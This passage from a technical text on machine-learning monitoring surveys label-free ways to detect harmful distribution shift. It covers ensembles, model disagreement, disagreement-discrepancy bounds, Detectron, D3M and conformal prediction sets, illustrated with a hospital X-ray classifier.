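Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under increasing shift. They applied 16 kinds of image corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested a model that predicts ad clicks, replacing a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values. The table lists the median, then the upper quartile, of expected calibration error across the shifted datasets.

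| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.100 / 0.136 |
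| Variational last layer | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.127 / 0.162 |

The ensemble performed best on images under the stronger shifts. On ad clicks, it was no better calibrated than a single network, although it ranked cases better at most levels of shift. The last-layer methods did not improve on a single network on CIFAR-10.

Even the ensemble's average confidence would often be too inaccurate an estimate of accuracy for the hospital in the running example. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the ensemble's calibration error was at least 0.110, more than twice the hospital's tolerance of 0.05. If most of that error is overconfidence, average confidence would overestimate accuracy by nearly as much.

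*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found a similar weakness under the same protocol. A deep ensemble was the best method at the strongest level of CIFAR-10 corruption, but its accuracy was 0.575 and its calibration error was 0.206. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, the ensemble's mean confidence was about 0.78. That level of confidence would probably set off an alarm, but it would suggest an error rate of 0.22 when the true rate was 0.425.

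### Whether a larger single network would do as well

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better simply because they use more computation. They doubled the number of filters in a single network, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong shift.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with single networks that performed as well. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one much wider network had nearly the same Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), at 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

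Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among ensemble members provides information that individual members don't. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But among images with the same average uncertainty across members, disagreement was almost the same whether or not the images were shifted. Disagreement rose under shift because each member's own uncertainty rose, so an operator could have seen much of the same change in the entropy of a single network's predictions.

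These results suggest that an ensemble isn't necessary, but they don't show that it makes a poor alarm. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network and acknowledge that training a single network to perform as well isn't always easy. Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks may be an example of this difficulty.

Disagreement may also shrink as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts from a simple case in which each ensemble member is itself the average of many networks. Suppose that 60% of a large population of networks give a film a probability of 0.99 and 40% give it 0.01. If each member averages a large group of these networks, every member gives about 0.60. The mutual information between members is then close to zero, but predictive entropy is still 0.67, because the disagreement has become part of the average member entropy.

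Kirsch suggests that wide networks do something similar internally. In ensembles of ten networks that read handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it. Ensembles of wider networks were also slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, so mutual information can still rank inputs well even when its values are low. But a mutual information threshold chosen for one ensemble may be wrong for another with wider networks.

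### Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model

Most of these experiments used networks trained from scratch. Developers now usually fine-tune a large pretrained model, and fine-tuned copies of the same model differ much less. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) report in *Asymmetric Duos* that these copies tend to settle in the same region of low loss, so combining them helps far less than combining networks trained from scratch.

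The ranking of methods can change as a result. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested methods on real shifts, such as wildlife cameras in new places and product reviews by new customers. Ensembling generally improved accuracy and calibration, but it failed for fine-tuned large language models. For those models, a variational last layer was far more accurate than the other methods, although last-layer methods had done poorly in the 2019 comparison.

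Newer methods reduce the computing resources that ensembles of pretrained models need. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. All members share the directions, but each learns its own strengths and biases. The method adds less than 1% to the number of parameters and performs about as well as an ordinary ensemble. But the members of that ordinary ensemble are similar copies, so matching its performance doesn't show that the new method's members make different mistakes. Each member also still has to process the input.

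The signal can be weak even when the model is very accurate. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (October 2026) used DINOv3-Huge, a large pretrained vision model, and four shifted versions of ImageNet. Across the three methods compared after fine-tuning, mean accuracy under shift was 0.83 to 0.84, but confidence separated shifted images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.68. On ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs in the same classes, no method did much better than chance.

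A signal this weak may still detect a shift across a whole window, even if it is useless for single images. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.55 means that the average scores in the reference data and the window differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 cases in each, that difference is about four standard errors. The operator could detect the shift but still wouldn't know whether it was harmful.

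Separately developed models can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The figure was 97% for two related Llama models on one benchmark, and over 99% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models tended to share more errors, so an ensemble of more accurate models may not be a better alarm.

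*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make voting less effective. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905.

Disagreement could still have revealed most of the vote's errors. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong on only 1.6%. The vote was wrong on 15.7%, so at least one model disagreed with it in about nine out of ten of those cases. Some of the disagreeing models were probably guessing, and an alarm would also have to handle disagreement on questions that the vote got right.

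### Choosing the members and the quantity to monitor

Five members is a sensible default for an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues found that larger ensembles, up to 50 members, did better, but that five gave most of the benefit. The gains from extra passes in Monte Carlo dropout also diminished after about five.

Different random seeds may give an ensemble enough diversity when its networks are trained from scratch, but members based on pretrained models probably need a stronger source. Zhou and colleagues pair a large model with a much smaller one of a different design, and add their raw scores using weights fitted on labelled data. This takes 10–20% more computation. The pair's confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones better in almost all cases, even when the small model was much less accurate.

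The improvement remained when Zhou and colleagues used the pair only to estimate confidence and kept the large model's predictions. A hospital could therefore add a second model without changing the output of an approved classifier. A later chapter describes an ensemble that monitors brain haemorrhage software alongside the clinical system.

Another option is to compare the classifier with a general-purpose model not fine-tuned for the task. In *Great Models Think Alike*, Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023) checked whether the two models place an image near the same training examples. The more the two sets of neighbours overlapped, the more often the classifier was right.

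Developers can also build an ensemble from a single network. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) randomly changes one hidden layer and adjusts the next to keep the output nearly the same on reference data. The resulting ensemble members agree on familiar inputs but can differ elsewhere, which suits an alarm because disagreement starts from a low baseline. However, because they all come from one network, they may keep its shortcuts.

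Mutual information is a poor choice as the only quantity to monitor. If a faulty scanner blurs every film so badly that all ensemble members give a probability of 0.5, half the predictions may be wrong, but mutual information is zero because the members agree. Predictive entropy and the confidence of the averaged prediction respond to both blurred films and disagreement, and the confidence can also be used directly in DoC or ATC. Mutual information is more useful as a second measurement, to help find out why predictive entropy has risen.

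It is also worth testing whether an ensemble improves the alarm. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) compared five uncertainty methods on seven real data streams, feeding each method's uncertainty scores to a standard change detector in place of the error rate. The entropy of a single network's predictions detected drift about as well as the more elaborate methods. SWAG, which fits a distribution to the weights a network passes through during training, was much better calibrated than the other methods but no better at detecting drift.

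## Using disagreement between models as a test

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two models predict different classes. It has the same units as error, but an operator can measure it without labels. Suppose the hospital trains a second copy of its X-ray classifier from a different random seed, and each copy has an error of 10%. The copies never disagree if they make exactly the same mistakes, and they disagree on 20% of films if they never get the same film wrong. To infer the error from the disagreement rate, the hospital needs to know how much the mistakes overlap.

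### Two copies of the same network

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the rate at which two copies of a network disagree is usually close to each copy's error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this in 2020 for copies trained on separate data, but Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds even when both copies are trained on the same images. The table shows their averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

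| What differed between the copies | Error | Disagreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the training images only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

They proved that if the ensemble of all such copies is calibrated, the two rates are equal on average over training runs. The proof is short for two classes. Let q be the share of copies that predict pneumonia for a film. Calibration here means that among films with a given q, a share q of the patients have pneumonia.

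Two randomly chosen copies disagree about such a film with probability 2q(1 − q). A single random copy misses pneumonia with probability 1 − q in the share q of patients who have it, and wrongly predicts it with probability q in the remaining 1 − q, so its error rate is also 2q(1 − q). Since the two rates match at every value of q, they match over any mixture of films.

For example, two copies disagree on average on 32 of 100 films with q = 0.8. Eighty of the patients have pneumonia. A random copy misses 16 of them and wrongly flags 16 of the other 20, which makes 32 errors. The result applies to a typical copy, not to the ensemble's majority vote, which would be wrong on only 20 of these films.

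The proof doesn't require the films to come from the reference data, so the equality can hold under a shift. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For pretrained networks, the equality held approximately in all but three of the twelve pairings of training style and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

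### The missing labels come back

The proof requires calibration on the data in the monitoring window, and checking that takes labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, called the approach circular for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues added the caveat to their final version. Kirsch and Gal also simplified the mathematics, showing that the expected disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct. It is therefore closely related to average confidence and has the same weakness.

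Suppose that after a shift, 90% of copies predict pneumonia for each film in a group, but only 60% of those patients have it. Two copies disagree on 18% of the films on average, while a typical copy is wrong on 42% (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9).

Estimating a model's error from disagreement relies on the models staying about as well calibrated as they were on the reference data. Kirsch and Gal found that deep ensembles were less well calibrated the more their members disagreed, even when the data had not shifted. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement rises, which is when an operator would want to use it.

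### Agreement on a line

Another approach uses disagreement between many pairs of models to estimate how a shift in the data changes accuracy. It builds on an earlier finding that, for many shifts, models' accuracies on the shifted data lie close to a straight line when plotted against their accuracies on the reference data. The line can be used to predict a model's accuracy on the shifted data, but fitting it requires labels for that data.

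Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks often lie on almost the same line, which can be fitted without those labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect several networks for the task and measure how often each pair agrees on the reference data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees in the window.
3. Convert all the rates with the probit function (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve), which makes the relationship straighter, and fit a line from reference agreement to window agreement.
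4. Apply the line to the deployed model's reference accuracy and convert the result back.

If the line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3, the X-ray classifier's reference accuracy of 0.90 becomes 1.28 on the probit scale. The line gives 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.80.

Baek and colleagues tested at least 150 networks on most shifts. The table shows how well a line fitted in each case. For the CIFAR-10 shifts, it also gives predictions from their fitted lines for a network that is right on 95% of the reference images.

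| Shifted data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Prediction from the accuracy line | Prediction from the agreement line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.879 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.836 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 | – | – |
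| Cancer tissue from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | – | – |

Where the agreement rates formed a line, the method's average error was at most 2 percentage points. But on CIFAR-10.2, the two lines give predictions 4 points apart, which is most of the hospital's 5-point tolerance.

The operator can see from the unlabelled data whether the agreement rates form a line. On Camelyon17 they don't, which is a useful warning but also means the method is weak on the one medical shift in the table. A line doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. After a concept shift that leaves the films unchanged, the agreement rates form a perfect diagonal and the estimated accuracy stays the same.

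The matching slopes and intercepts seem to be particular to neural networks. Baek and colleagues didn't find them with random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers or linear models. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) studied a simplified network with random, fixed weights in its first layer. They proved that the lines for error and disagreement can have the same slope but different intercepts, and that whether a line appears depends on what the models have in common, such as their training data. Ridge regularisation, a common way of preventing overfitting, makes the relationship only approximately linear.

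Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, found that on corrupted CIFAR images the linear relationships weakened as calibration error grew. They also measured disagreement between whole sets of predicted probabilities, using measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That divergence was the best at telling corrupted images from clean ones, by a small margin, but the worst at estimating model error. Across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, its estimates had a median error of 19.6%, against 8.1% for the ordinary disagreement rate.

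### Searching for a model that disagrees

Copies of a network can share a shortcut and agree on films that they all get wrong. Instead of waiting for copies to differ, one can search for a model that agrees with the classifier on the reference data and disagrees with it as often as possible in the window. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call such a model a critic. For a classifier h and a critic h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

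Δ(h, h′) = disagreement rate in the window − disagreement rate on the reference data

Replacing the critic with the correct labels turns both disagreement rates into error rates. It follows that

error in the window = reference error + Δ(h, correct labels)

The hospital can't compute the last term without labels, but if it finds a critic with a discrepancy at least as large, it has an upper bound on the error. Suppose the critic disagrees with the X-ray classifier on 3% of the reference films and 18% of the week's films. The discrepancy is 0.15, so the bound is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, which is above the true error of 0.20.

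Because the hospital has only a sample of films, the bound needs an extra term. For it to hold with probability 1 − δ, one adds

√((n_ref + 4n_window) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_ref × n_window))

With 1,000 films in each set and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 0.107. Even if the critic found no discrepancy, the bound would be 0.207, above the alarm limit of 0.15. The hospital would need about 4,600 films in each set to reduce the extra term to 0.05.

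The bound also depends on which critics are allowed. Suppose 40% of the week's films come from a new scanner that the classifier handles well. An unrestricted critic could agree with the classifier on every film from the old scanner and disagree on every film from the new one. The discrepancy would be 0.40 and the bound at least 0.50, although the true error is still 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, an unrestricted critic's largest possible discrepancy equals the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs, a general measure of how much they differ. Such a critic therefore detects harmless changes in the inputs as well as harmful ones.

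Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only critics that are linear functions of the network's features or class scores. Their key assumption is that the trained critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels. They argue this is plausible because the correct labelling is probably simple in terms of the features, and nobody chose it to make the classifier fail.

The assumption excludes concept shift, since the derivation uses the same correct labelling in both periods. It is also doubtful for networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which aims to make the features of reference and deployment data look alike, leaving a critic little to distinguish them by. The table gives results for networks trained in other ways, over shifts in 11 image collections.

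| Method | Mean gap between estimated and true error | Shifts where the true error was no higher than the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12% |
| DoC | 0.105 | 17% |
| ATC | 0.067 | 30% |
| Bound, critic uses features | 0.281 | 100% |
| Bound, critic uses class scores | 0.150 | 99% |
| Bound, class scores, no sample-size term | 0.083 | 76% |

With domain-adversarial training, the bound from class scores held in only 75% of cases.

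The confidence-based estimators were usually too optimistic, so alarms based on them would tend to come late or not at all. The bound tends to be too high, which can cause false alarms. If it were 0.15 too high for the X-ray classifier, it would be 0.25 in a week when nothing had changed, and the alarm would sound, so a bound above 0.15 isn't evidence of harm. The bound is more useful for reassurance, because a value below 0.15 is good evidence that the week is safe if the assumption holds.

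### A problem with the training losses

Training adjusts a network in small steps that reduce a smooth loss function. A disagreement rate isn't smooth, because two predictions either match or don't, so researchers train critics with a smooth substitute. In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the usual substitutes are inconsistent when there are more than two classes, meaning that minimising them may not give the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic.

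A critic disagrees with the classifier if it scores any other class higher than the one the classifier chose. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss instead compares the score of the chosen class with the average score of all the others. If an input is slightly more common in the window than in the reference data, disagreeing on it would increase the discrepancy, but the loss can still be lower if the critic agrees. With ten classes, this happens for inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the window.

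Underestimating the discrepancy makes the bound too low, so it looks tighter but the true error can exceed it. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that pushes the probability of the classifier's chosen class towards zero and lets the critic divide the rest freely among the other classes. It produced a larger discrepancy than the old loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Even with this loss, error exceeded the bound more often than it should have when they chose a small δ. The two losses are equivalent when there are only two classes, so switching would not affect the hospital's pneumonia classifier.

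### Detectron

A hospital that only wants an alarm can skip the bound and use Detectron, the method from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). Detectron trains critics to stay accurate on the labelled training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on a small unlabelled batch, such as the window's data. It raises an alarm if these critics disagree with the model significantly more often than critics trained the same way on batches of reference data.

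The comparison matters because a flexible critic can disagree on some cases in any small batch. If critics usually disagree on 8 of 50 ordinary films, 9 of 50 in the window means little, but 20 would be suspicious.

Detectron's original loss is also inconsistent when there are more than two classes. When Marchant and colleagues replaced it in a test on predicting five levels of heart disease, the AUROC for separating shifted batches of 10 patients from ordinary ones rose from 0.82 to 0.91. With batches of 50 patients, the AUROC was already 0.995 with the original loss.

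Detectron's main drawback for a hospital is that it needs the original training data and has to train new critics for every batch it checks. Privacy rules may prevent the hospital from keeping the data, and the training takes time and computing power.

### D3M, step by step

Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid both requirements. It replaces the search for a critic with random draws from a Bayesian last layer:

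1. Train the classifier with a variational Bayesian last layer, which gives a bell curve for each class score instead of a single number. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
2. Draw a batch of m films, with replacement, from reference data that the model didn't train on.
3. For each film in the batch, draw a set of scores from the bell curves, convert them into probabilities and pick a class at random according to those probabilities. Compute how often the picked classes differ from the deployed model's predictions.
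4. Repeat step 3 to get 5,000 disagreement rates and keep the largest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to get 1,000 of these maximum rates, and set the threshold at their 90th percentile for a false alarm level of 10%.
6. In deployment, compute the maximum rate for a batch of m unlabelled films in the same way, and sound the alarm if it reaches the threshold.

Once the threshold is set, the hospital only has to run the model and draw random numbers. It doesn't need to retrain anything or keep the training data.

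Classifiers that differ only in their last layer mostly agree, and picking classes at random makes up for that lack of variety. But it also changes what D3M measures. Step 3 draws scores separately for each film, so a set of picked classes doesn't come from one coherent alternative classifier. The chance that a picked class differs from the model's prediction is also exactly 1 minus the model's confidence, unless one rescales the scores first. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled them only for Camelyon17, so in their other tests D3M was responding to the model's confidence on the films in the batch.

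In the running example, mean confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.88. If every film had the average confidence, the largest of 5,000 disagreement rates would typically be about 11 out of 50 on reference films and 16 out of 50 in the later week. D3M could well detect this increase. It would have much more trouble with the classifier that relied on scanner markers, because the classifier's confidence hardly fell when its accuracy did.

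Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of D3M, which actually searches for the classifier that disagrees most with the deployed one, keeps false alarms low and detects harmful shifts given enough data. The proof assumes two classes and no concept shift. In the proof, a shift counts as harmful if some alternative classifier, about as accurate as the deployed one on reference data, disagrees with it more often after the shift than before. This is different from a rise in error beyond the hospital's tolerance. If the alternative classifiers are very flexible, most shifts count as harmful.

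Even the idealised version can fail if the deployed classifier is poor to begin with. Two classifiers with a reference error of 0.10 can disagree on up to 20% of the reference films. If the alternatives disagree at least as much on reference films as they can in the window, the chance of detecting a harmful shift is about as low as the false alarm rate, and using more films won't raise it.

### How often the tests detect a harmful shift

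Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other tests at a false alarm level of 10%, using three shifts known to raise error. In one, a heart disease model moved from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The others were CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17. The table gives the share of shifted batches each test detected, for batches of 10 and 50 cases.

| Test | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
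| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Classifier trained to tell the two sets apart | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

CIFAR-10.1 looks so much like CIFAR-10 that the last two tests detected the shift less than 10% of the time, the rate expected from false alarms alone. Detectron, D3M and the deep ensemble did much better, presumably because the shift affects the model's predictions more than the images' general appearance. With only 10 tissue images from Camelyon17, Detectron and D3M did far better than the other tests. For 50 heart patients, however, the best test was the classifier that told the two groups apart.

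All these shifts were harmful, so a test that responded to every change in the inputs would get a perfect score. Nguyen and colleagues turned the deep ensemble into a test by comparing the distribution of its predictive entropy in the two sets, and a different comparison might have done better or worse.

D3M's reported detection rates are probably higher than a hospital would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly because they gave high detection rates on these same shifts, which a hospital couldn't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only training runs whose false alarm rate on fresh reference data was below 10%, and kept training until they had ten such runs. A hospital could select runs the same way, since this needs no labels from deployment.

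D3M's detection rate also varied widely between runs. For 50 heart patients, its mean was 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with a standard deviation of 0.04 for Detectron. A hospital trains its monitor once, so it may get a bad run, and a low false alarm rate wouldn't reveal this. With larger batches of 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99% of shifted batches on all three datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

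### Results on hospital records

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, and D3M checked batches of 200 patients at a false alarm level of 5%.

In one experiment, the model learned from patients admitted before mid-2017 and then made predictions for each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, although the period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the tests it was compared with. This is the more informative of the two hospital results because it shows that D3M can avoid raising many alarms when patients change but errors hardly rise.

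The other experiment changed the patients' ages. The model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then tested on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance fell clearly as that share grew, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. But all the methods detected it, including those that check only for changes in the inputs, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer methods based on disagreement.

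The age test also involves a large prevalence shift. Only 0.8% of the younger patients died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of those over 85. A rule that predicted survival for everyone would fall from 99.2% accuracy to 92.2% between the two groups, without any change in how well it told patients apart.

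## Using conformal prediction sets as a signal

Conformal prediction gives each film a prediction set, a list of every class it can't rule out. Its target is coverage, the share of cases whose set contains the true label. A set with one class suggests that the classifier can identify the class, and a longer set suggests that it can't. An operator might therefore hope that sets grow when errors rise.

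### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction works with any trained classifier, provided some labelled cases were kept out of training. Suppose the hospital has a four-class version of its classifier, 999 labelled reference films held out from training, and a target coverage of 90%.

1. Give each reference film a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.
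2. Sort the 999 scores and use number 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900 from the bottom as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new film, compute the same score for every class and keep the classes that score at most 0.70. These are the classes with a probability of at least 0.30.

| Normal | Pneumonia | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Prediction set | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Pneumonia | 1 |
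| 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.03 | Pneumonia, effusion | 2 |
| 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 | Empty | 0 |

The classifier is least certain about the last film, but that film's set is empty because no class reaches 0.30. With this score, average set size can fall as films get harder to classify, so an operator should also count empty sets. Another common score, used in adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one. It tends to give large sets when the probabilities are nearly equal.

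### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes exchangeability. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from an unchanging population meet this condition.

If the 999 reference films and the new film are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new film's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It falls within the threshold when its rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of exactly 0.9. For n reference films and a target of 1 − α, Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, state the general result:

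1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit holds only if no scores tie. Neither limit requires an accurate or calibrated classifier, because a poor one produces larger sets. But the probability is an average over possible reference samples as well as new films. For any one sample of 999, true coverage typically differs from 90% by about a percentage point. A shift generally breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies.

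### Set size needs no labels, but coverage does

Measuring coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, requires labels. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), for example, tracks how often sets miss the true label on satellite images as land use changes, using every image's label. A fall in coverage therefore can't by itself be a label-free alarm, and an operator with those labels could also compute the error rate directly.

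An operator also generally cannot infer coverage from unlabelled data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested pairs of populations like World A and World B in the earlier chapter and found that the label-free outputs were identical in all 180 pairs.

Average set size can be computed without labels, but it may not track the error rate. The two-class classifier in the running example has a reference error of 0.10. At a target of 90%, almost every film gets exactly one class, so set size can hardly change. Suppose the hospital therefore chooses 95%, and the resulting threshold gives a film both classes if its confidence is 0.88 or less.

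| Per 1,000 films | Reference data | Overconfident after a shift | Software update lowers confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-class sets (wrong) | 850 (50) | 850 (150) | 650 (20) |
| Two-class sets (wrong predictions) | 150 (50) | 150 (50) | 350 (80) |
| Average set size | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Error | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

After the shift, the classifier makes 100 more high-confidence mistakes, so coverage falls while its prediction sets stay the same size on average. The software update changes no predictions, but it moves 200 films below the confidence limit, which makes the average set larger. An alarm set at an average size of 1.25 would miss the shift and give a false alarm after the update.

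The size of real prediction sets can be just as unresponsive to a fall in coverage. In *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calibrated sets on ImageNet at a target coverage of 90%, then tested them on three shifted collections. Coverage was 81% on new photographs of the same classes, 50% on artistic renditions and 3% on photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The average set size was 2.5 on the first collection and 3.4 on both of the others, even though coverage on those two differed by 47 percentage points.

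Recalibrating without labels can remove even this weak signal. One such method treats the model's predictions on the shifted data as correct labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a simple version of this method fixes the expected set size in advance, whatever the shift. Over 41 levels of shift, the average size stayed at about 0.80, while the share of misclassified inputs that the sets accepted ranged from 11% to 77%.

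### Coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks, each predicting one field of a sales record. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees on records from before February 2020, then calibrated APS sets at a 90% coverage target on half of the records from February to July 2020. Lee measured coverage on the other half and on later records. The coverage figures are averages over 50 training runs.

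| Field to predict | Coverage, February–July 2020, % | Coverage, later, % | Change in predictive entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment terms | 90.8 | 13.7 | −1.98 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5 | 21.8 | −0.75 |
| Sales group | 83.6 | 12.4 | −1.27 |
| Shipping point | 91.2 | 72.7 | +0.47 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0 | 83.7 | – |
| Plant | 92.0 | 81.4 | +0.18 |
| Delivery terms, per sale | 95.5 | 87.0 | +0.36 |
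| Sales office | 99.9 | 99.9 | +0.03 |

Entropy fell in the three tasks where coverage collapsed, meaning the models had become more certain, and Lee reports that their prediction sets shrank. An alarm for rising entropy would have detected the moderate losses of coverage but missed these collapses.

Tests for a change in the data did not separate these cases either. Three standard detectors found a shift in all eight tasks, including sales office, where coverage held. The strength of their signals correlated at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. One of the three used a cut-off of 0.002, far below the conventional 0.1, so its alarms are weak evidence of a shift.

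The collapse was partly due to the choice of features. For the shipping condition and sales group tasks, the most important feature was the sales document's identification number, and the training and later records had only about 2% of these numbers in common. Many developers would leave such a feature out. When Lee repeated the exercise on records from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2 points of coverage, so the models could have passed a test on ordinary data.

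Lee proposes checking before deployment how much of a model's total feature importance comes from its top feature. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage across the eight tasks, and 0.85 when Lee added eight tasks from other fields. The correlation was much weaker for other types of model, at 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for a neural network. An operator could use the check to decide which models to watch closely, but it can't detect when a shift happens.

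Coverage also varied widely between training runs. For shipping point, the mean was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, because a minority of runs had very low coverage. A copy of a model from another training run can therefore be a poor predictor of how well the deployed copy will perform after a shift.

### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale uses conformal p-values to accumulate evidence against exchangeability case by case. The p-value of a new case is the share of all scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its score, with ties broken at random. If 49 of 999 reference films score higher than a new film, its p-value is at most 0.05. Conformal p-values can also flag single inputs, as in COMPOSER, a sepsis model that a later chapter describes.

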